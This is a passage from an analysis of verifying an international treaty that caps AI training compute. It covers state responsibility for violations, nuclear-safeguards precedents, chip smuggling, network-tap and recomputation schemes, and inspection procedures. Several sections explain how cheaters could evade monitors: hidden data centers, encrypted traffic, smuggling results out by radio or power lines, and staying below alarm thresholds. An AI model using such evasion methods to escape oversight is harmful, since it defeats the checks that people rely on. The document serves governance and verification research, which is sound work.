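| 4 | a state organ, such as a ministry, an army or a provincial government | the people involved were acting officially | an army laboratory trains a model above the cap |
| 5 | a body with legal power to exercise public authority | it was using that authority at the time | a company that certifies training runs for the regulator issues a false certificate |
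| 8 | people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control | the state's instructions or control extended to the act itself | a ministry tells a private developer to exceed the cap |
| 11 | anyone whose conduct the state later adopts | the state clearly accepted the act as its own | a government declares a company's forbidden model a national project |

Rank does not matter under Article 4. If a provincial government ran a forbidden project, the country would be in breach even if the national government did not know about it. Article 7 adds that officials acting in an official capacity act for the state even when they exceed their powers or disobey orders. Otherwise a government could escape responsibility by showing that its officials had ignored an order.

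Under Article 5, whether a body's conduct counts as an act of the state depends on what the body was doing. The commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose arrests count as acts of the state but whose ticket sales do not. Training a model is more like selling tickets, so it probably would not count under Article 5.

State ownership of a company is not enough to satisfy Article 8. After Iran's 1979 revolution, a tribunal for American companies' claims refused to hold Iran responsible when a state-owned oil company seized property, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to order the seizure. By the same reasoning, the US government's purchase of about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 did not make Intel's acts the government's own.

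The usual example for Article 11 is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. As far as the judges could establish, the militants who stormed it were acting privately. But Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue, and the judges treated it as an act of Iran from that point on, though praise alone would not normally be enough.

### How much control is enough

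Courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed to fight Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for supporting the contras but not for the abuses, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred.

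The court applied the same test when Bosnia sued Serbia over the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that Serbia had supported these forces with money and equipment and paid some of their officers. But Bosnia had to show that Serbia had given instructions for each operation or had effective control over it, and the court found neither for the massacre. It also required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was so grave.

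Between these judgments, the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test. It held in the 1999 Duško Tadić case that a state is responsible for an armed group's acts if it has "overall control" of the group, which means helping to organize, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as paying for or equipping it. The state need not order each operation. The ICJ declined to use this test for state responsibility in 2007.

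Suppose a government pays for a laboratory's chips and helps to plan its research, but nobody can show that officials discussed the one training run that broke the cap. Under the effective control test, the run is not the state's act. It might be under the looser overall control test, but an accuser would first have to persuade a court that this test covers companies. *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a database kept by the tribunal's successor, IRMCT, collects passages in which the judges justify the looser test by pointing out that an organized group has a chain of command. A company has one too, but the judges also say that if a group "is not militarily organised", the accuser must show specific instructions or later public approval.

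### Failing to prevent a violation

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to stop a private act. The underlying duty, which lawyers call due diligence, requires a reasonable effort, and a state that makes one has complied even if the effort fails.

The ICJ found that Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb forces than any other government, must have known there was a serious risk of genocide, and did nothing. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia could have prevented the massacre, only that it had means of trying and plainly did not use them. The court declared that Serbia had broken its duty, but it awarded no compensation because nobody could show that an effort would have succeeded.

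The Corfu Channel case suggests how a monitor might prove what a government knew. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ never established who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines. The court accepted that a state's control of its territory can make direct proof impossible, so the accuser may rely more on inference, but it added that control alone does not prove knowledge. A government that kept inspectors out of a data center therefore could not insist on a signed order as proof, but the monitor would still need facts that pointed clearly to official knowledge, such as a power company's reports to a ministry.

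A treaty could avoid the question of what a state knew by making each state responsible for everyone under its jurisdiction. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, a state is responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own. An equivalent rule for AI would put a state in breach whenever anyone on its territory exceeded the cap.

The choice of rule can matter more than the quality of the evidence. In the table, which uses illustrative probabilities, a monitor is 90 percent sure that a company carried out a forbidden run. The other probabilities are conditional on the run having taken place.

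| Rule | What else the monitor must establish | How sure it is of that | Chance that the accusation holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State direction or control | officials ordered or controlled the run | 20% | 18% |
| Due diligence | officials knew of the risk and failed to act | 60% | 54% |
| Responsibility for everyone under its jurisdiction | the run took place on the state's territory | 99% | 89% |

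The broadest rule is the easiest to apply, but it would put governments in breach for crimes they had tried hard to prevent. A hostile intelligence service could also put a rival state in violation by bribing one of that state's engineers. The rule is more defensible if the automatic consequences are mild, such as stopping the training run, accounting for the chips and admitting inspectors. Heavier penalties should also require proof that officials were involved or negligent.

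### South Korea's enrichment experiment

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a government-funded laboratory, had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The product averaged about 10 percent uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and reached 77 percent in places. It contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium that the agency counts as a significant quantity.

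The government said it had discovered the experiments only in June 2004 and that only KAERI's president had authorized them. It also denied that the state had known about a 1982 experiment to separate plutonium.

There were reasons to doubt this. South Korea had run a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1970s. It refused IAEA requests to visit KAERI's laser center in December 2002 and April 2003. It admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and it kept insisting that the laser program used no nuclear material. In the plutonium case, inspectors had found suspicious particles in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea acknowledged the experiment only in 2004.

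But officials whom KAERI had misled might have behaved the same way. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that KAERI did not tell its ministry until late June 2004, apparently because it thought it could conceal such a small amount. The institute says that four or five researchers took part, while the IAEA's report puts the number at about 14 for the whole series of laser tests since 1993. A larger group would have had more difficulty keeping the secret from the ministry.

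South Korea's safeguards agreement required the state to report its nuclear material, so the state was responsible for the failure to report, whoever had done the experiments. The agency therefore did not have to decide who had known. In November its board called the failure "of serious concern", but also noted the small quantities and welcomed South Korea's cooperation (IAEA (2004)). It did not say whether it believed the government. VOA's *IAEA Will Not Refer Seoul to UN Over Nuclear Experiments* (2004) reports that the agency decided against sending the case to the UN Security Council while it was still considering whether to send Iran's.

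Some critics saw favoritism. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) points out that Iran had used 8 kilograms of uranium in similar experiments, not much more than South Korea's 3.5. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Iran was also building an industrial enrichment plant. The article also counts at least ten South Korean enrichment experiments, but the IAEA's count of ten includes preparatory tests that did not enrich any uranium.

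### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the state laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s, he and a network of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003, American and European authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya and found centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said that no government official had authorized the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

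Khan later said that he had taken the blame to protect his country, and in 2008 he claimed that the army had known about a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. Pakistan denied it. Khan had a motive for both his confession, which brought him a pardon, and his later account, which cleared his name, so neither is good evidence by itself. In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some centrifuge parts to compare with equipment in Iran. The comparison helped to show that most of the highly enriched uranium found on the Iranian equipment had come from abroad, but it could not show who in Pakistan had approved the sale.

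Even if Khan acted without permission, Pakistan may have been responsible. He headed a state laboratory and supplied its technology, and under Article 7 an official who disobeys orders still acts for the state. Pakistan's best defense would be that he was trading privately for profit.

But Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the sales could not have violated it even if Musharraf had ordered them. In April 2004 the Security Council filled part of this gap with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw and try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons to private groups. An AI agreement would leave a similar gap for states that did not join.

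### A private laboratory exceeds the cap

A private company declares a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP but uses 2 × 10^24, twice the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. The company, its staff and its chips are all in one country, so only that country could answer for the run. To show that the run was an act of the state, the monitor would need evidence that officials had ordered or controlled it, such as a ministry's instructions or minutes of a meeting where they approved the larger run.

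Close ties between the company and the government would not be enough to make the company's act a state violation. A Just Security article arguing for sanctions cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also quotes American officials who say that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The contracts are weaker evidence than they seem, because DeepSeek publishes its models and a contractor can use them without the company's help. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to assist intelligence work, but the law does not prove that the government ordered DeepSeek to do so.

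American developers have such ties too. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month earlier, the army had made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir reserve officers. If one of these executives approved a forbidden run for their company, they would be acting privately, but if they ordered it as an army officer, they would be acting for the United States.

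A contract can also be ambiguous. Suppose a ministry orders a model that must reach a certain test score, and the company secretly breaks the cap to reach it. A state is not normally responsible for a contractor who carries out lawful instructions unlawfully. If officials knew nobody could reach the score under the cap, the contract would look more like an instruction to break it. But algorithms improve quickly and unevenly, so the officials could plausibly say they had expected the company to find a better method.

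To judge whether a state failed to prevent the run, the monitor could look for warnings that officials had received, such as a whistleblower's letter or an application for a larger power supply. People would be better sources than chips, since chips do not record who knew about a run. Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblower programs depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A large training run needs many engineers, but perhaps only one minister and one chief executive would know that the state had ordered it.

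### Smugglers supply the chips

Suppose the laboratory used chips smuggled into the country. The exporting state might be responsible for letting them leave, a transit state for letting them through, and the receiving state for leaving them unregistered. The receiving state would also be responsible for the training run if the treaty covered everyone under its jurisdiction.

American prosecutions show what evidence is likely to be available. According to the Super Micro indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the front company could not store or use the "massive quantities of servers" it bought, and brokers sent most of them on to China. In a smaller case, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s from the company Hao Global reached China. Another case concerns 400 older A100 chips and a firm named Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say never dealt in real estate. Epoch AI's account traces the chips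 through companies and middlemen and mentions no orders from Chinese officials.

To attribute the smuggling to China, an accuser would need more evidence, such as a purchase order from a state agency or payments from its account. Proof that a customs officer took a bribe to let a shipment through could be enough, because the officer misused an official power, and the state is responsible for that even though it forbids bribery. It would not be responsible if the same officer smuggled chips home from a holiday, because the officer would be acting privately.

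Epoch AI notes that reselling the restricted chips is legal inside China, which has no duty to enforce American export controls, so under present law China has not even failed to prevent a violation. A treaty would have to create that duty, for example by requiring each state to outlaw trade in unregistered chips. The monitor could then ask how many dealers the police had investigated and whether they had followed up tips. Prosecutions of smugglers would be good evidence of diligence but not proof, since a government could prosecute small dealers and leave the state's own suppliers alone.

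### A firm rents machines in a third country

A Chinese company might rent a cluster in Malaysia and use it to train a model above the cap. According to Just Security, Chinese laboratories have already done something similar, using cloud services in third countries and physically carrying training data to clusters in Southeast Asia. American export controls generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips abroad, with some exceptions, when Epoch AI reviewed them in April 2026.

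Malaysia would naturally be the first state to answer for the run, because it can enter the building, seize the logs and cut the power. If the agreement required it only to make a reasonable effort to prevent such runs, the monitor would need to show that officials knew or should have known about this one, perhaps from the cloud company's customer checks. If Malaysia had not joined the agreement, only China could be in breach, and only if the agreement covered its companies' work abroad.

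To show that China had directed the run, the monitor would need to find official instructions, as in the first case. It might find a record that officials had approved the export of the training data, since China reviews some data transfers for security. Such a record would show that they knew about the transfer, but not that they knew how much compute the company would use.

The company could also rent the machines through a new subsidiary registered in Singapore. Just Security reports that Chinese technology companies on an American blacklist have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. International law generally treats companies as separate from their owners but disregards that separation when a company exists only for fraud or evasion. A treaty could avoid disputes over each subsidiary by holding the host state responsible for the chips and the parent company's home state responsible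 for whoever controlled the work. Both states would then have a reason to check the customer. The treaty should also specify which state has to declare the run.

### Researchers continue a banned project abroad

The MIRI draft also restricts research, and researchers can carry their knowledge across a border more easily than a company can move its chips. Suppose some American researchers move to a country outside the agreement and develop a forbidden training method there. That country would not be in breach because it never joined the agreement. The United States would be in breach only if it had sent the researchers, or if the agreement required it to control its citizens abroad.

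The Chemical Weapons Convention has a rule of this second kind, which requires each party to criminalize prohibited acts by its citizens anywhere in the world. Under a similar AI rule, the monitor would check whether the United States had passed such a law and made a reasonable effort to enforce it. The monitor could not expect much more, since governments cannot easily arrest people abroad and democracies seldom stop their citizens from emigrating.

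Salaries from a government agency or regular reports to an official might be evidence that the United States had sent the researchers. If the researchers remotely used chips in the United States, part of the work would take place there, and American authorities could cut off their access.

The case is hardest when the researchers return and the government gives them a laboratory. In 1960 Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann, a Nazi official, in Argentina and took him to Israel, which put him on trial. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, described the abductors as volunteers. Israel's decision to try Eichmann was good evidence of its involvement, because the abduction had served a purpose that only a state could carry through. Hiring the six researchers would be weaker evidence, because a government might want their skills even if it had not approved of the project. If it also classified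 their results and used them in a military program, it would come closer to adopting the work as its own.

### Should governments have to report violations?

A treaty could require a government to report any violation on its territory within, say, 30 days of learning about it. The host government has the police, the courts and the company's records, so it will often know first. Epoch AI notes that the US Commerce Department blocked Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before the allegations became public in the indictment. Under a reporting rule, the other parties would have learned about the missing chips in time to look for them.

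A complicit government could use the report as cover. It could order a forbidden run, then report the company when inspectors came close, jail a manager and keep the model. Khan's televised confession may have given Pakistan similar cover.

The timing of a report helps to distinguish innocent governments from complicit ones. Suppose the monitor sees a 20 percent chance that a government was complicit in a company's violation. Innocent governments report before anyone asks in 60 percent of cases, and complicit ones in 10 percent. An early report should then lower the monitor's suspicion to 4 percent. If the government waits until inspectors ask for a visit, when 90 percent of innocent governments and 70 percent of complicit ones would report, the suspicion should fall only to 16 percent. (These figures are illustrative.) South Korea's disclosure was closer to a late report. It came after two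 refused visits and, as the Arms Control Association explains, after South Korea had ratified a protocol that gave inspectors wider powers.

A government's conduct after reporting is also informative. South Korea let inspectors interview the scientists, take samples and seal the equipment, while Pakistan kept investigators away from Khan. A treaty could therefore reduce the penalty for failing to prevent a violation if the government reports it early and gives inspectors the access South Korea gave. Reporting should not protect the government if officials are later found to have ordered the run, and a false report should itself be a violation.

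On balance, the duty to report seems worth having, because it requires a complicit government to give an account that inspectors can check instead of staying silent. But a duty to report only what officials know would reward them for not looking, so governments would also have to audit their large data centers. A report also would not remove the benefit of the violation. Inspectors could watch the company delete the forbidden model, but they could not be sure that no official had kept a copy.

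## Resolving ambiguous findings

A monitor that has a suspicious power record, an incomplete log or a late government report still has to reach a conclusion. It can look for other evidence with different sources of error, and it can follow a procedure that the parties agreed on before the dispute.

### Layers that would fail together

Baker and colleagues argue that each of their six layers (on-chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work) could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. The on-chip layer could use secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every job. The sensor layer would also need trusted computers to rerun samples of the declared jobs. Under whistleblower programs, staff would meet regularly with monitors, and interviewers would look for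 inconsistencies between employees' accounts.

The table takes weaknesses that Baker and colleagues describe and shows which layers each would affect.

| Weakness | Layers it would undermine | Layers that could still work |
|---|---|---|
| A state secretly alters hardware from its own suppliers | on-chip features, and possibly taps and sensors | the three that rely on people |
| A data center encrypts traffic between chips and withholds the key | network taps | the other five |
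| The violation is small | sensors, because of their margin of error, and the layers that rely on people, because few need to know | on-chip features and taps |
| Developers spread training over thousands of consumer devices | on-chip features, taps and sensors | the layers that rely on people, because many would take part |
| A few loyal, closely watched employees do the work | whistleblower programs, interviews and some intelligence work | the three technical layers |
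| The state stops cooperating | nearly everything else | intelligence work |

The six layers therefore provide fewer than six independent checks. The technical and human layers complement each other best. Anyone who secretly changed a chip's design would normally need several colleagues to sign off, and any of them could report it. Large projects also have many potential witnesses. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But Baker and colleagues warn that AI may take over much of this engineering, which would weaken all three human layers at once.

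Extra layers also help little if they all cover the same sites. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors have a 99 percent chance of detecting a forbidden run at a declared data center but only a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden data center. A careful cheater would build a hidden one, and more sensors at declared sites would not raise the 40 percent chance of finding it. Chips that block forbidden work could help with hidden sites, but monitors would first have to track down the chip factories and the older chips that lack this feature, mostly through human sources and satellite images.

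### Recording traffic and checking it later

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way to combine network taps with recomputation at existing data centers. It assumes that the owner's government and companies may be colluding to cheat, and that the monitor's may be colluding to steal the owner's models. Neither side can trust the other's chips. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya therefore has each side use its own computers and compare the results.

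1. The owner divides its servers into sealed units of perhaps a few hundred chips, connected to the outside only by monitored cables. A tap on each cable converts the traffic into hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the data.
2. The monitor receives the hashes but not the traffic. A glass splitter sends the owner an identical copy, so the owner can recalculate the hashes and check that the tap is sending nothing else. The owner stores the traffic and lists what each stretch of it was.
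3. Later, the monitor chooses some hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching data to a sealed room inside the data center. The room holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the monitor and one by a third party.
4. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and reruns the declared job with the recorded model, software versions and batch size. It then checks whether the job followed the rules, for example by using an approved model.
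5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, both governments receive a very short result, and nothing else leaves the room.

If the rerun needs a fast AI chip that the monitor does not trust, a simple trusted device gives the chip the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer. The chip can then match that answer only by doing the calculation.

A check can fail in three ways, some more ambiguous than others. If the owner cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check, whatever reason it gives. If rerunning the job gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the job, but its records may also be wrong or the equipment faulty. If the clusters produce different results, nobody learns the outcome of the check and an investigation begins.

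Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share *p* of the records is false and every check of a false record exposes it, the chance that *n* checks find at least one is

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

A data center with 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be about 3 percent of that total. If the same share of records were false, 92 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The one-gigawatt site in the earlier example would need about 6,600 checks. Checking records is still much more precise than compute accounting, which would need to measure that site's total to within a small fraction of a percent. But if one honest record in a thousand also failed to match, the 6,600 checks would find about seven mismatches in honest records and three in false ones.

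A cheater might leave the forbidden work out of the records and smuggle its results past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks monitors could realistically keep such leaks below kilobits per second, but not stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, it would take almost 17 years to smuggle out a model with 33 billion parameters at two bytes each. But the same leak could carry about 11 megabytes of text a day, so the system would be much better at stopping someone from removing a secretly trained model than from using one on site. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes a related approach, measuring how well permitted work predicts each word that leaves the site. A cheater could hide results only in the part that can't be predicted.

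Cankaya's alternative to the sealed room is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. In one experiment, a single A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens as claimed. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take one chip about 28 days, which a large data center could spare. However, these proofs cannot yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

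The system cannot detect an undeclared site, since nobody would have installed taps there. It also suits inference better than training. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's price. For a large training run, however, the sealed unit might have to be the entire cluster, because otherwise the monitor would have to tap the much faster links inside it.

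Nobody has built the whole system. *If you can't trust then verify*, which explains the idea to general readers, stresses at Cankaya's request that many pieces still need extensive work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is fairly optimistic about this kind of scheme and says serious effort could make data centers verifiable within a few years.

### From a question to a pause

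Cankaya leaves open how an investigation should proceed after a mismatch, but wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice. This seems too ambitious, because the evidence may support neither finding, as with the missing recording at Karaj.

Baker and colleagues instead suggest responses that become more burdensome as suspicion grows. For the data center with 10,000 H100s that drew steady power for three weeks, the monitor would first ask for an explanation. If the owner said the chips had been summarizing legal documents, investigators could rerun more samples from those weeks and interview more of the staff. The monitor could next ask for more intrusive checks, such as more detailed results from tests that normally show only whether the site complied. Eventually, the owner might let foreign inspectors read its code.

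In extreme cases, the monitor could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its chips during the inquiry. At the rental price used earlier, this site would lose about $3.4 million a week. If the monitor put the chance of a violation at 25 percent, a week's pause would be worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $13 million of harm from an actual violation. A dangerous model could easily do more harm than that, but the monitor might have to compensate owners who turned out to be innocent.

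Partial penalties are the hardest of these responses to justify. Baker and colleagues propose them to deter a state from committing a series of violations, each too ambiguous to punish fully. But if the monitor imposed a quarter of the normal penalty whenever it was 25 percent sure of a violation, three-quarters of the penalties would fall on innocent owners. It would be fairer to penalize only a repeated pattern or, as with broken monitoring devices, a failure to cooperate.

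### Commissions and challenge inspections

Baker and colleagues say that permanent consultative commissions have helped with requests for clarification in arms control. The best-known is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to discuss compliance with their agreements on missiles and missile defenses. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

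The commission settled several disputes in the 1970s. In 1973 the United States saw what looked like extra missile silos under construction. Soviet officials said they were for launch control, and after further observation the Americans dropped the matter in 1977. Moscow complained that large shelters over American silos under repair blocked its satellites' view, and the United States made the shelters smaller. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted it was late in dismantling some old launchers and agreed to a new deadline. These disputes were easier to settle because the Americans could keep watching the silos and both sides could easily change what they were doing. The commission could not compel either side, and it did not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, for which the Soviet government kept giving false explanations.

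The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, June 2026) says that states do not use these inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. An accuser may also fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused will demand an inspection in return.

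The MIRI draft borrows from the convention but sets shorter deadlines.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Deadline | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | either side | none | either side can refuse to agree |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, clarification | any member | answer within 10 days | nothing, but the answer may be unhelpful |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | any member | access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country | three-quarters of the executive council, within 12 hours |
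| MIRI draft, Article XI clarification | any party | acknowledgment within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days | nothing, but the explanation may be unhelpful |
| MIRI draft, Article X challenge inspection | any party or the executive council | access within 24 hours of the council's decision | any member of the executive council |

Under Article XI of the draft, a party dissatisfied with the explanation can take its concern to the executive council. The council can share relevant information, hold closed technical meetings or consider a challenge inspection. If it finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. Scher and colleagues chose a five-day deadline because AI changes quickly, and say that even five days may be too long.

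The MIRI draft's rule for approving inspections is a serious weakness. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects, while the draft requires a consensus of the council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Unless the accused country loses its vote, either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would still have its own intelligence agencies and all the technical body's information, which the draft gives to both countries. But the draft would be better if it copied the convention's voting rule as well as its inspections.

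Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 methods of checking compliance in 33 treaties and found that agreements with many parties used inspectors from an international institution about ten times as often as agreements between two countries. They propose such an institution for AI, with a global network that would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly in computing activity could automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse a powerful rival.

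Automatic inspections would also be less insulting, because an honest company could set one off. But they would be frequent if the trigger were too sensitive. The test in the earlier example flagged 297 honest data centers, while the MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections per country each year. Requiring a second, independent alarm would reduce the 297 to about nine, so a first alarm could trigger only a request for records. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave how to set the triggers to future work. The parties would have to keep part of the settings secret, or a cheater could stay just below the threshold.

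Such a network would also have more trouble with hidden sites than with known ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic controllers noticing. The comparison fits a data center where inspectors already work, but not a hidden one that inspectors don't know exists.

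### Grading an uncertain finding

When an inquiry ends without a clear answer, the monitor still has to describe what it knows. The U.S. Department of State's annual report *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses separate terms for different degrees of certainty. A "violation" means the United States has determined that a state broke a binding obligation. A "compliance concern" means there is reason to think the state may have done so, but the facts or the law remain uncertain. For political commitments that are not legally binding, the report refers to "adherence" instead of compliance.

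Its finding on Burma is milder still. It concludes that the available evidence does not show that Burma violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but expresses continuing concern about the country's secrecy over past nuclear work. The details are in reports from 2011 and 2012, so the question has stayed open for more than a decade. An AI monitor could also leave a case open instead of having to clear or condemn the state.

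The terms are more careful than the "likely violation" that the Reagan administration announced on ambiguous evidence about Soviet nuclear tests. But they still combine factual doubt, which more inspections would help reduce, with legal doubt, which only negotiation would help resolve. An AI monitor should say which kind of doubt remains. Unlike the American reports, it could also publish a rough probability, so that readers could tell a 30 percent concern from an 80 percent one.

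The American reports are further limited because a party to the agreements writes them. The 2025 edition finds that the United States complied with all its obligations. It also leaves some findings to secret annexes. FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized an earlier edition for accusing other countries while offering little evidence. An international body could apply the same grades to every party, and its findings would be harder to dismiss as politics.

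### Secrets, sources and speed

Companies and armies would object that intrusive checks expose their secrets. In Cankaya's sealed room, the monitor's computers would handle the owner's models and customers' data, and leaking even a few bits could matter. To guard against this, the owner sees everything that leaves the room and can check that it is only the agreed result. The monitor's computer could still be programmed to leak one bit by failing, so the parties would limit how many failures they tolerate before investigating.

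This works well for routine checks but less well in the later stages of an inquiry, when people may read the code. Baker and colleagues note that a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that countries should share their AI research openly, which would leave fewer secrets to protect and less to gain from racing ahead. But the country with the best methods would have to give them to its rivals, so it has the least reason to agree.

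Governments also cannot always reveal how they know something, as with the American tracking data on the 9M729. One solution is to use the intelligence only to decide where inspectors should look, and to base the public finding on what they see. In 1993, partly on the strength of American satellite images, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was visible to everyone and nobody had to reveal an informant, though it did not prove what was at the sites. To protect a source better, inspectors could visit the suspected site along with several others chosen at random, but this would soon use up a quota of 20 inspections a year.

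The most difficult objection is that AI may advance too quickly for inquiries to keep up. The Standing Consultative Commission spent about four years on the suspicious silos, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Even the five days that the MIRI draft allows for an explanation may be too long. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s can complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and the owner could copy the finished model before the explanation was due.

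A precautionary pause is the best response to an ambiguous finding, because it stops the suspected work while the inquiry continues. The monitor would have to be able to order one within hours, and a pause would not help against a hidden site or a model that already existed. Stored hashes let monitors reexamine old traffic with better software, so a cheater would have to fool future tests as well as present ones.

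The monitor can do this only if the owner still has the traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, owners might keep sensitive data for only a few days, which is too short for most inquiries. A treaty could allow this ordinarily but require the owner to preserve everything from the moment any party raises a concern, just as the owner would have to keep a broken monitoring device.
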